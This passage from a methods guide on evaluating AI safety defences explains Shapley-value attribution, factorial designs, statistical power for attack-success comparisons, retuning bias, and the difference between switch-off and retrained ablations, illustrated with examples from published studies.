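where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain module i, and |S| is the number of modules in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first, as *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, is the fraction of the k! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three modules, the weights are 1/3 for joining the undefended model, 1/6 for joining each of the other modules alone and 1/3 for joining both.

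*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a three-player game whose payoffs can represent the percentage-point gains from three modules. Alone, modules 1, 2 and 3 gain 7, 11 and 14 points. Modules 1 and 2 together gain 18, modules 1 and 3 gain 21, modules 2 and 3 gain 23, and all three gain 25. Module 1 therefore adds 7 points to the undefended model, 7 to module 2, 7 to module 3, and 2 to modules 2 and 3 combined. Its Shapley value is 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3 ≈ 5.33.

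| Module | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 11.33 |
| Sum | 32 | 13 | 25 |

The usual argument for this rule is that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the gain of the full method.
- Symmetry: two modules that add the same amount to every set without them get equal values.
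- Null player: a module that never changes the result gets zero.
- Linearity: when the gain is the sum of two separate gains, a module's value is the sum of its two separate values.

Shapley values are linear, so if the headline gain is an average over two attacks, each module's Shapley value is the average of its values for those attacks. This holds for gains in percentage points but generally fails for ratios, because the proportional fall in an average rate is not the average of the proportional falls.

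Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, show how the leave-one-out figure relates to the Shapley value. Module i comes last in (k − 1)! of the k! orders, which is a share of 1/k, and in those orders it adds exactly its leave-one-out figure L(i). So

φ(i) = (1/k) × L(i) + (the contribution from all other orders).

The two figures match only if the module's average addition in the other orders is also L(i). For module A in the running example, L is 10 and the only other order gives 20, so the figures differ. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that the two can never be equivalent if the contribution from the other orders is non-zero. That is too strong, because they are equal whenever the modules don't interact.

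### What the average hides

Equal Shapley values don't show whether two modules are interchangeable or useless without each other. If the rate is 40% undefended and 10% with both modules, each module's Shapley value is 15 percentage points both when either module alone lowers the rate to 10% and when neither has any effect alone.

| Attack success with either module alone | Interaction | Shapley value of each | Loss from removing one |
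|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | 15 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | 15 | 10 |
| 25% | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 40% | +30 | 15 | 30 |

A developer who sees only "15 points each" and drops one module to save money could lose nothing or the whole gain. The average is the same in both cases because the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the modules involved, as *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the running example, A gets its separate effect of 20 points plus half of the −10-point interaction, which makes 15.

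Comparing Shapley values with leave-one-out figures recovers some of this information. ModelLens, a system that recommends AI models for a given dataset, relies partly on each model's name and written description. In *ModelLens*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of these inputs both ways. The name and description each contributed significantly alone, but each added less when the system already had the other, because both help identify the model. Leave-one-out obscured this overlap, but the Shapley analysis captured it by also counting cases where the system had only one of the two.

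The Shapley value was not enough by itself even there. A value of 15 is consistent with every row of the table above, and it indicates redundancy only when compared with a leave-one-out figure of 0 or 10. With more than two modules, this comparison also doesn't show which other module overlaps with the one being tested, so researchers need a figure for each pair.

Such a figure has to deal with the fact that two modules may interact differently depending on a third. In the three-module example, modules 1 and 2 have no interaction when module 3 is off: 18 − 7 − 11 + 0 = 0. When it is on, the interaction is 25 − 21 − 23 + 14 = −5. *CONCORD-Rec* keeps the two results separate, calculating the interaction between two of its components once for each setting of the third. A standard alternative is the Shapley interaction index, which averages them:

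I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 2)! / (k − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. With two modules, only the empty set qualifies and the index is the ordinary interaction. With three, the weights are 1/2 and 1/2, so modules 1 and 2 get −2.5. The index reveals the redundancy between them but not that it appears only in the presence of module 3. With three or four modules, a table of all the versions is short enough to publish, and it is more informative than any index.

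Wever and colleagues found a further limit, which remains even when every combination is tested. They study hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. One of their analyses evaluates every mixture of a default configuration and a tuned one, treating each setting as a module. For one language model, this analysis attributed most of the improvement to the learning rate. Another analysis estimated how much performance could improve if each subset of settings had the best possible values. By that measure, the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum, which controls how far earlier updates carry over into later ones, were equally important and largely redundant with each other. The tuning procedure had happened to adjust the learning rate, but adjusting momentum could have brought a similar improvement.

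Developers of a safety method can be misled in the same way. If they spend months refining a loss term but keep the first draft of a dataset, a factorial test will probably show that the gain came from the loss term. That result is correct for the method they built, but a better dataset might have made the loss term unnecessary.

### The cost of testing every combination

The number of versions doubles with each added module, from 8 for three modules to 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. How much compute it takes to test them all depends mainly on whether the modules change training. If every module is a filter that only reads text and decides whether to block it, researchers can run each filter once on the same prompts and answers, log its decisions and use the log to calculate the results for every combination. Datasets, loss terms and training stages do change training, so researchers have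 to train a separate model for each combination.

Testing every combination is practical when there are few modules and none needs training. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five modules for an AI agent: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent answered 43% correctly with tool use, reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five modules, and 22% with tool use alone. Planning has a Shapley value of −5.7 points, so it lowers accuracy modestly on average. But the agent with every module except planning scored 42%, so removing planning from the full agent gains 18 points. A developer who started from the full agent would learn more from that comparison than from the average.

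Some systems need every module to work. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests all 16 combinations of four agent modules, running each module with either the model under test or a small default model, Llama-3-8B. A module is "off" when Llama-3-8B runs it, and v measures the improvement over an agent that uses Llama-3-8B for every module. When researchers use a substitute for a safety training stage, the stage's Shapley value likewise depends on how good the substitute is.

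With more modules, researchers can draw random orders, add the modules in each order and average what each module adds. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe this procedure, the simplest form of sampling. Pairing each order with its reverse often makes the estimate more precise. In the three-module example, the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give estimates of 4.5, 10 and 10.5, compared with exact values of 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33. Those two orders already require testing six of the eight versions, so sampling saves little with three modules. With ten modules, twenty orders require testing at most 182 of the 1,024 versions. Sampling more orders does not remove the measurement error in each version's attack success rate, and measuring interactions takes more test prompts than measuring single effects.

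Another way to reduce testing is to assume that interactions among large groups of modules are negligible. Wever and colleagues found that interactions among up to three hyperparameters explained nearly all the variation in performance. If that held for ten safety modules, researchers would need to estimate 175 effects instead of 1,023. But the study was of hyperparameters, not safety modules, and the assumption would fail for a defence in which every part depends on all the others.

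Fractional designs also save runs, by testing a fixed part of the full set of combinations. The price is that some effects become impossible to separate. Suppose a team adds a useless module C to the running example and tests four versions out of eight: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. The gains are 20, 20, 0 and 30. To estimate the effect of C, the team subtracts the average gain without C from the average gain with it:

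(0 + 30)/2 − (20 + 20)/2 = −5.

C does nothing, but it appears to make the model 5 points less safe. The −5 is half of the interaction between A and B, because this design confounds that interaction with the effect of C. If A and B were synergistic, C would appear to help.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a better fraction for an agent with four components. It tests eight of the 16 versions: no components, each of the six pairs and all four. This separates the effect of each component from interactions between two components, using half the runs of the full test. But an interaction between any two components produces exactly the same pattern in the eight results as an interaction between the other two. The design is therefore suitable for finding which components matter on average, but a team that wants to claim synergy between two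 particular components should run the other eight versions.

### Whether interacting causes have shares at all

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to dividing credit among interacting causes. He criticized attempts to apportion human traits between genes and environment with the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population among its sources. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, counting bricks cannot divide the credit, and comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin also argued that the division holds only for the particular mix of genes and environments in the population studied, so it does not reveal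 how the causes work.

Like the mortar and the bricks, normalisation and reversal in TERM produce the gain jointly, so no further experiment would reveal how many points belong to normalisation. Lewontin's point about populations applies too, because a Shapley value depends on which other modules are on the list. Suppose the developers in the running example install a second copy of A that adds nothing when the original is present. The system behaves exactly as before, with attack success still at 10%, but A's Shapley value falls from 15 to 8.33, the copy also gets 8.33, and B's value falls from 15 to 13.33.

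The best reply accepts most of this. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a gain, and calculating it does not uncover a division that was already there. Rozemberczki and colleagues say that such methods define an "allocation principle" for rewarding players. The uniqueness theorem shows that only one division meets the four axioms, but not that the axioms suit a given purpose. They are attractive for sharing a bonus between two teams that each built a module, but less relevant to deciding which module to remove, because that decision doesn't have to be fair to the modules.

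*Compositional RL* uses Shapley values to rate language models that work in groups. It interprets a model's value as its expected usefulness over all the groups it might join, an interpretation that doesn't rely on fairness. Similarly, a safety module's Shapley value is a forecast of its benefit for someone who doesn't yet know what else will be installed. In the running example, a developer who thinks B is as likely to be present as absent should expect A to lower attack success by 15 points, while one who knows that B is already running should expect 10.

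## How many runs and prompts an attribution needs

The calculations so far have treated every attack success rate as exact. Measuring the same method again would usually give a somewhat different rate, and an ablation subtracts one of these uncertain rates from another. Five things can change between measurements.

| Source of noise | What differs on a repeat | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled prompts | Which harmful requests the test includes | More distinct requests |
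| Training seed | The random numbers that set, for example, the order of the training examples | More training runs |
| Attack's random search | Which jailbreaks the attack finds | More runs of the attack |
| Text generation | Which answer the model gives to the same prompt | More answers per prompt |
| Grader | Which answers count as harmful | More graders, and checks against human labels |

### A two-point effect on 100 prompts

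Suppose 10% of 100 prompts succeed against a full method and 12% succeed against the version without its filter. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. If the two versions face different prompts, their errors combine to 4.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the filter's contribution runs from about −7 to +11 points. The filter could be harmful, useless or very valuable. For an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 prompts per version.

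Some differences in the earlier tables are this small. For example, X-Boundary's separation loss appeared to raise attack success from 15.5% to 17.5%. Without thousands of prompts or a more sensitive test, it is safer to treat those two rates as equal.

The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, and jailbreak prompts often aren't. One set of 1,212 prompts in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) combines 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. A model that refuses a request in one template is more likely to refuse it in another. With m versions of each request and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 100 prompts consist of 20 requests in five wordings each, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3 and the set is as informative as about 33 independent prompts. *A Calibrated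 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate the error.

### Scoring the same prompts under both versions

Some prompts break almost any model and others break almost none. If both versions face the same prompts, much of this variation cancels out. The McNemar test does this by counting only the prompts on which the versions differ. Let b be the number that succeed only against the ablated version, and c the number that succeed only against the full method. The test statistic is

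(b − c)²/(b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Both rows below have 1,000 prompts, with attack success at 12% for the ablated version and 10% for the full method.

| Overlap between the versions | b | c | Succeed against both | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same prompts succeed | 30 | 10 | 90 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| Mostly different prompts succeed | 110 | 90 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

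An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.15 in both cases, so pairing helps a great deal when the versions have the same weaknesses, but hardly at all otherwise. With 100 prompts, the result isn't significant even with pairing. If the ablated version fails on two prompts that the full method passes, and the full method fails on none that the ablated version passes, the exact form of the paired test still gives a p-value of 0.5. At least six prompts must differ, all in the same direction, before the result is significant.

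Ablated versions are most likely to share weaknesses if they start from the same pretrained model. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models and measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts succeeded against each one. After correction for sampling noise, the success rates correlated at 0.984 for two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training, and at 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

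Researchers can reduce the noise from text generation by sampling several answers to each prompt, averaging them, and comparing the averages prompt by prompt, which is called pairing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, so the reduction could differ on safety tests.

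### Why more prompts do not replace more training runs

A McNemar test can show that two trained models differ, but not that the module caused the difference, because models trained the same way with different seeds can also differ. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports on a small Llama model trained five times on the same harmless data, with only the seed changed. In the most extreme case, the five resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the same 440 harmful requests. The choice of requests therefore cannot explain the gap, although randomness in text generation contributed to it.

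Wang explains why extra prompts don't remove this noise. Randomness in text generation acts separately on each prompt, so it averages out over many prompts. A training seed affects the answers to many prompts together. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs, R the number of runs per version and τ²/n the remaining noise from n paired prompts, then roughly

Var(difference) = 2σ²/R + τ²/n.

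Take σ = 2 points, and use the first row of the McNemar table for the prompt noise.

| Training runs per version | Prompts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.90 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.84 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.41 points |

Using five training runs halves the error, but using ten times as many prompts barely changes it. A σ of 2 points is realistic, because *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds.

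Bhaskar Krishnamachari's 2026 guide, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting observations from the same run as independent. It recommends summarising each run as one number and calculating the error across runs. For a paired comparison, the guide estimates the number of runs needed for 80% power as 8(s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. If each version's standard deviation across runs (σ) is 2 points and the versions are uncorrelated, s is 2.8 points, so detecting a two-point effect takes about 16 training runs of each version. Giving both versions the same seed may not make their runs true pairs, because removing a dataset changes how the program uses its random numbers.

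Few safety papers use close to 16 runs, but large effects need fewer. *DACE* (2026) retrained its method and a competing one with three seeds each, and the main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. The differences in compliance with harmless requests were so small that *DACE* attributes them to seed noise. Over-refusal can also vary more between seeds than harmful answers do. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), changing the seed moved over-refusal on one benchmark by up to 8.0 points, compared with at most 2.3 points for harmful answers.

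Both the full method and its ablated versions need repeated training runs. *HARC* (2026) retrains its defence with three seeds but uses only one for each competing method. An ablation table with that imbalance would show how much the full method varies, but a bad result for an ablated version could still come from an unlucky run. Modules that don't change the model's weights, such as TERM, avoid training noise, though their measured effects apply to the particular model tested.

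The attack and the grader can introduce errors that more prompts don't remove. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), repeating an attack with new seeds or slightly different settings overturned the original conclusions about two defences, RepNoise and TAR. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and ideology, because they ignored variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. If a grader is equally lenient with the versions with and without a module, it distorts the difference between their rates less than the rates themselves. But if the module changes the style of refusals, the grader may misjudge one version more often than the other.

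### Why interactions need more data

Consider a two-by-two test of modules A and B with n observations per version, each with variance s². Module A's main effect is its average effect with B off and with B on:

M(A) = ½[ASR(∅) − ASR(A)] + ½[ASR(B) − ASR(AB)].

Each of the four rates has variance s²/n and a weight of ½, which contributes ¼ × s²/n, so the variance of the main effect is s²/n. The interaction uses the same four rates at full weight:

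I(A, B) = ASR(A) + ASR(B) − ASR(AB) − ASR(∅).

The interaction estimate has a variance of 4s²/n, and its standard error is twice that of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times as many observations, and one half as large needs 16 times as many. For example, a module that lowers attack success by 12 points alone and 20 points alongside another module has a main effect of 16 points and an interaction of 8 points.

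The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Interactions of that size that reach significance are overestimated more than threefold on average, because only an unusually large error makes them significant. The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect, and Gelman notes that interactions can be as large as main effects or larger.

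In the earlier example, attack success was 40% with neither module, 20% with either alone and 10% with both. With 100 separate prompts per version, module A's main effect is 15 points with a standard error of 4.0, so it is unlikely to be chance. The interaction is −10 points with a standard error of 8.1, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, a study needs about 57 prompts per version. For the interaction, it needs about 510. Using the same prompts for all four versions and calculating the interaction prompt by prompt would usually lower both numbers.

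A leave-one-out loss compares only two versions and has variance 2s²/n. An interaction of the same size needs twice as much data per version. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives the same result in terms of power. If a second factor completely removes an effect that the first study had an 80% chance of detecting, a two-by-two study with equally large groups has only a 51% chance of detecting the interaction. The blog also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't. A module may have a significant effect without the filter and a non-significant one with it even though the two effects are nearly equal, so researchers have to test the difference between them.

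When the modules change training, these requirements also apply to training runs. With σ = 2 points and one run of each version, the standard error of an interaction is at least 4 points, however many prompts the researchers use.

### When retuning removes a module's credit

Settings that suit the full method may not suit its ablated versions, as with ABS-Align's training length. This can make removing a module look more harmful than it is, and adding more runs or prompts won't correct the bias.

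Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, show how large this effect can be. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and a common remedy is to mix in safety examples. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless datasets Dolly and Alpaca, with and without safety examples. For training without safety examples, they also tuned the learning rate, batch size and related settings.

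| Version | Attack success, Dolly | Attack success, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data, ordinary settings | 15.96% | 18.46% |
| Safety data added | 4.81% | 9.81% |
| No safety data, retuned settings | 4.62% | 8.08% |

The safety data contributes 11.15 points on Dolly and 8.65 on Alpaca when measured against the ordinary settings, but −0.19 and −1.73 when measured against the retuned version. The Dolly rates come from a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, so the difference of −0.19 points is a single request.

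The experiment shows that this model didn't need safety data to get from 16% to about 5%, but not that safety data is useless. Kim and colleagues didn't retune the version with safety data, and retuning might have improved it too. A-GEM, another method that uses safety data, brought attack success on Dolly down to 0.58%. Retuning also reduced compliance with harmless prompts from 80.48% to 74.76%.

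The learning rate can also decide which of two datasets looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on a web dataset and a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset did better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one, with three seeds for each comparison. They argue that researchers should judge each dataset at the settings that suit it best. *AsFT* (2025) reports similar sensitivity in safety training, where two defences that rely on safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

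*MambaSL* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, uses a fairer procedure: it searches for settings separately for each ablated model. Removing one component left only an eighth of the configurations to search, so the paper widened the search over the remaining settings. The ablated model improved but still did worse than the full model on some datasets, which is better evidence for the component than the original comparison.

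### Choosing and crediting modules on the same prompts

Suppose developers test ten candidate modules, each on 100 prompts, by adding them to a method with a true attack success rate of 10%. None of the modules has any effect. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 5.7% on average, an apparent gain of more than four percentage points. An ablation that reuses those results will show the same gain because it contains the same chance errors.

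Krishnamachari's remedy is to design and tune on one set of tests and report results on another. Chang and colleagues apply the same principle to find the prompts that break a model most often. They choose the prompts using half of the model's answers and calculate the success rate from the other half, so luck in the first half can't inflate it.

Selecting an attack can bias a comparison in the other direction. In the same study, of the 91 templates, the one that worked best against one model also worked best against a model safety-trained with a different seed in 67% of pairs. If researchers pick the strongest template against the full method and reuse it on the ablated versions, only the full method faces an attack chosen for its weaknesses. The ablated versions then look safer than they are, so the removed modules get too little credit.

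Testing many differences produces false findings even if no results were selected beforehand. A table with five modules and four attacks contains 20 comparisons. If no module has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The first McNemar example, with a p-value of 0.002, would just pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison, not just those a researcher would choose to report. Correction is especially important in a full factorial test of five modules, which estimates 31 effects.

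### What an ablation table should report

A non-significant loss is weak evidence that a module does nothing, since a small test would often miss a useful effect. To claim that a module has no meaningful effect, researchers need to set a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. In the ablations of a robotics paper, *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), five changes to the method each lowered performance by one to three points, within the paper's margin for equivalence. But the interval excluded zero for two of them, so the paper describes their effect as "no more than a few points" instead of no effect.

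For readers to judge the differences in an ablation table, it should report:

- the number of distinct harmful requests, and how many wordings, attack attempts and answers the researchers used for each;
- the number of training runs for every version, including the baseline, with the result of each run;
- each version's difference from the full method, in attack success and in over-refusal, with a confidence interval that accounts for shared prompts and for variation between runs;
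- how the researchers tuned each version, and with what budget;
- which prompts they used to choose the modules and which to credit them;
- the total number of comparisons and the correction for them.

A second, independently trained copy of the full method belongs in its own row of the ablation table. Both copies have the same modules, so any difference between their results is noise. If removing a module changes the result by no more than that difference, the gain cannot yet be attributed to that module.

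## Switching a part off versus retraining without it

The ablations so far have been of two kinds. Luo and colleagues tested CRAFT's rewards by training, for each reward, a new model without it. Dang and colleagues tested TERM's parts by disabling them one at a time while the same trained model ran. Researchers call both experiments ablation, but the two can give very different figures for the same part.

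A switch-off ablation disables a component of a finished model and measures how much that model now relies on it. A retrained ablation trains again from the same starting point with the component left out, and measures what the method would have achieved without it. Let ASR(S; T) be the attack success rate of a model trained with the modules in S and run with the modules in T. For module i,

switch-off loss = ASR(N; N without i) − ASR(N; N),

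retrained loss = ASR(N without i; N without i) − ASR(N; N).

Suppose attack success is 10% with the full method. Switching off a group of layers raises it to 40%, but a model trained without those layers reaches only 15%. Of the 30-point increase from switching the layers off, 5 points remain after retraining, and the other 25 are damage that the rest of the network learns to avoid when it is trained without those layers.

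Retraining can also reveal the effect of a part that can't be switched off in the finished model. ABS-Align, for example, disables safety neurons only during training, and training without that step more than doubles the attack score.

A developer deciding what to build next usually needs the retrained loss. Someone worried about attackers tampering with a published model needs the switch-off loss, because an attacker who disables a component won't retrain the model to refuse without it. For many modules, though, only one of the two experiments makes sense.

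| Part | Suitable experiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, loss term or training stage | Retraining | The finished model contains its effects but not the part itself |
| Edit to a layer's activity while the model runs | Switching off | The weights are the same with and without it |
| Filter around the model | Switching off | The model and the other filters stay the same |
| Layers or neurons of the trained network | Either | The two experiments answer different questions |

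The entries for edits and filters assume that developers trained the model without them. If an edit was active during training, or if developers set the other filters' thresholds with a given filter in place, switching that part off leaves a system adapted to having it.

The influence of chosen data can be made possible to switch off, but only if this is planned before training. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes a retrieval model that confines this influence to a separate module during training. On one attack used to check the result, the ordinary model scored 0.999, a model retrained without the data scored 0.493, and the model with its module switched off scored 0.492. Adding the same kind of module to a finished model with frozen weights left the score at 0.999, because switching off the module didn't remove what the original weights had already learned from the data.

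### What goes in a component's place

A filter can simply be absent, but the later layers of a network still need some input where a disabled component's output used to be. Researchers have several ways to supply it:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a near-copy of the input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.
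- Optimal ablation uses the constant that makes the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. A component outputs 8 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, and later layers refuse whenever they receive more than 4.

| Replacement | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 100% | 0% |
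| Zero | 0% | 0% |
| Average over harmful prompts (8) | 100% | 100% |
| Average over an equal mix (5) | 100% | 100% |
| Output on a random prompt from that mix (8 or 2) | 50% | 50% |

Every replacement destroys the model's ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but you need both columns to see this. On attack success alone, the component looks essential under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. An optimised constant has the same problem. If researchers choose it using only harmful prompts, they will get a value above 4, and removing the component will appear to do no damage.

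Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the harm from losing the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. To measure deletion, they ask how well the model could do without the component. They replace the component's output with an optimised constant, which gives the smallest loss of any replacement that carries no information about the input.

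They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods for a typical component therefore comes from spoofing.

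Zero is not a neutral value to a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, though it can be close to neutral. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. In five of them, average activity was close to zero, and the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where average activity was often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested attention heads, small units within a layer that move information between words. Disabling the five most important heads for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages, a difference well within the variation between repeats. Checking a component's usual output is a quick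 way to see whether zero is a reasonable choice, and repeating the ablation with a second replacement value is better still.

### Whether the information is really gone

Even with a sensible replacement, an ablation may remove too little. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, found a case where this reversed the conclusion. They studied models that use a 32-frame ultrasound clip of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To test whether a model uses the ventricle, they filled that region with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, since blacking it out would add a conspicuous artefact. As a control, they did the same to another region of equal area.

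Experts had traced the ventricle in only two frames of each clip, so those frames were the natural ones to alter. The table shows the results for one model, a video transformer.

| Frames altered | Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | Cases where the prediction hardly moved |
|---|---|---|
| The two traced frames | 0.95 times | 95% |
| The whole clip | 2.0 times | 62% |

The last column counts cases where neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the region highlighted by an attribution map (a picture of what supposedly influenced the model) changed the prediction. The whole-clip test shows that the model uses the ventricle, at least in some cases. A researcher who ran only the two-frame test would conclude that the model ignores it. With only two frames altered, the model could still get what it needed from the other 30.

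A safety test can leave information behind in the same way. If a defence edits a layer's activity at every word of an answer, switching it off for the first few words tests only the edits at those words. If a conversation repeats a harmful request in several messages, hiding one message doesn't show that the model can refuse without seeing the request.

Information can survive within a single layer too. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a simple detector trained to read some fact from the layer's activity. That activity is a long list of numbers, h, and a linear probe reads a weighted sum of them. Its weights define a direction w. If w has length 1, researchers can remove it with

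h′ = h − (h · w)w,

and see whether the model still does its task. They commonly take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the fact, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the altered activity to check whether the fact was gone, and usually it wasn't. In a transformer that tracked the depth of nested brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the removal and after refitting. In a Mamba network that tracked whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training seeds each, 58 of the 60 refitted probes were within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy.

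Jiang explains this with a layer h = (y, y), where both numbers equal the fact y. If a probe reads the first number, removing the direction it defines leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the rest of the model reads the first number, its performance collapses, and if it reads the second, its performance doesn't change. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do its task without y. On the bracket task, deleting one direction removed close to a third of the model's accuracy, even though a new probe could read the depth.

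Removing directions repeatedly is a better test than removing only one. Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. On the odd-or-even task and a task about combining permutations, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 3.9% for the same number of random directions. Performance on these tasks therefore depended mostly on representations that had seemed unused when only one direction was removed.

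The random control is essential because deleting many directions does damage whichever ones are chosen. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer lowered accuracy by between 31% and 64%. The comparison was clearer for the transformer at 32 directions, where removing the probes' directions lowered accuracy by 83% and removing random ones lowered it by 4%. Many of the erasures also hit the limit before the probes fell to chance, and a fact may remain in a form that no linear probe can read.

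Suppose researchers remove one direction associated with harmful requests from a model's activations, and the model still refuses those requests. Before concluding that the model doesn't need to recognise harm, they should train a new detector on the altered activations. If the detector can still identify harmful requests, the information remains, and the experiment hasn't tested whether the model needs it. Removing a single direction is still useful for narrower purposes, such as measuring how much an attacker could achieve by deleting exactly that direction.

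### Self-repair

Even completely removing a component can understate what it did, because other components can offset the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts and tracked the score of the model's preferred next word. Often, a later attention layer then raised that word's score more than it had before, and some late layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. When the ablation was in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a middle layer that directly contributes 10 points may therefore lower the score by only about 3.

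Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, caused models to learn to compensate for a disabled part. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout cannot be necessary for this behavior.

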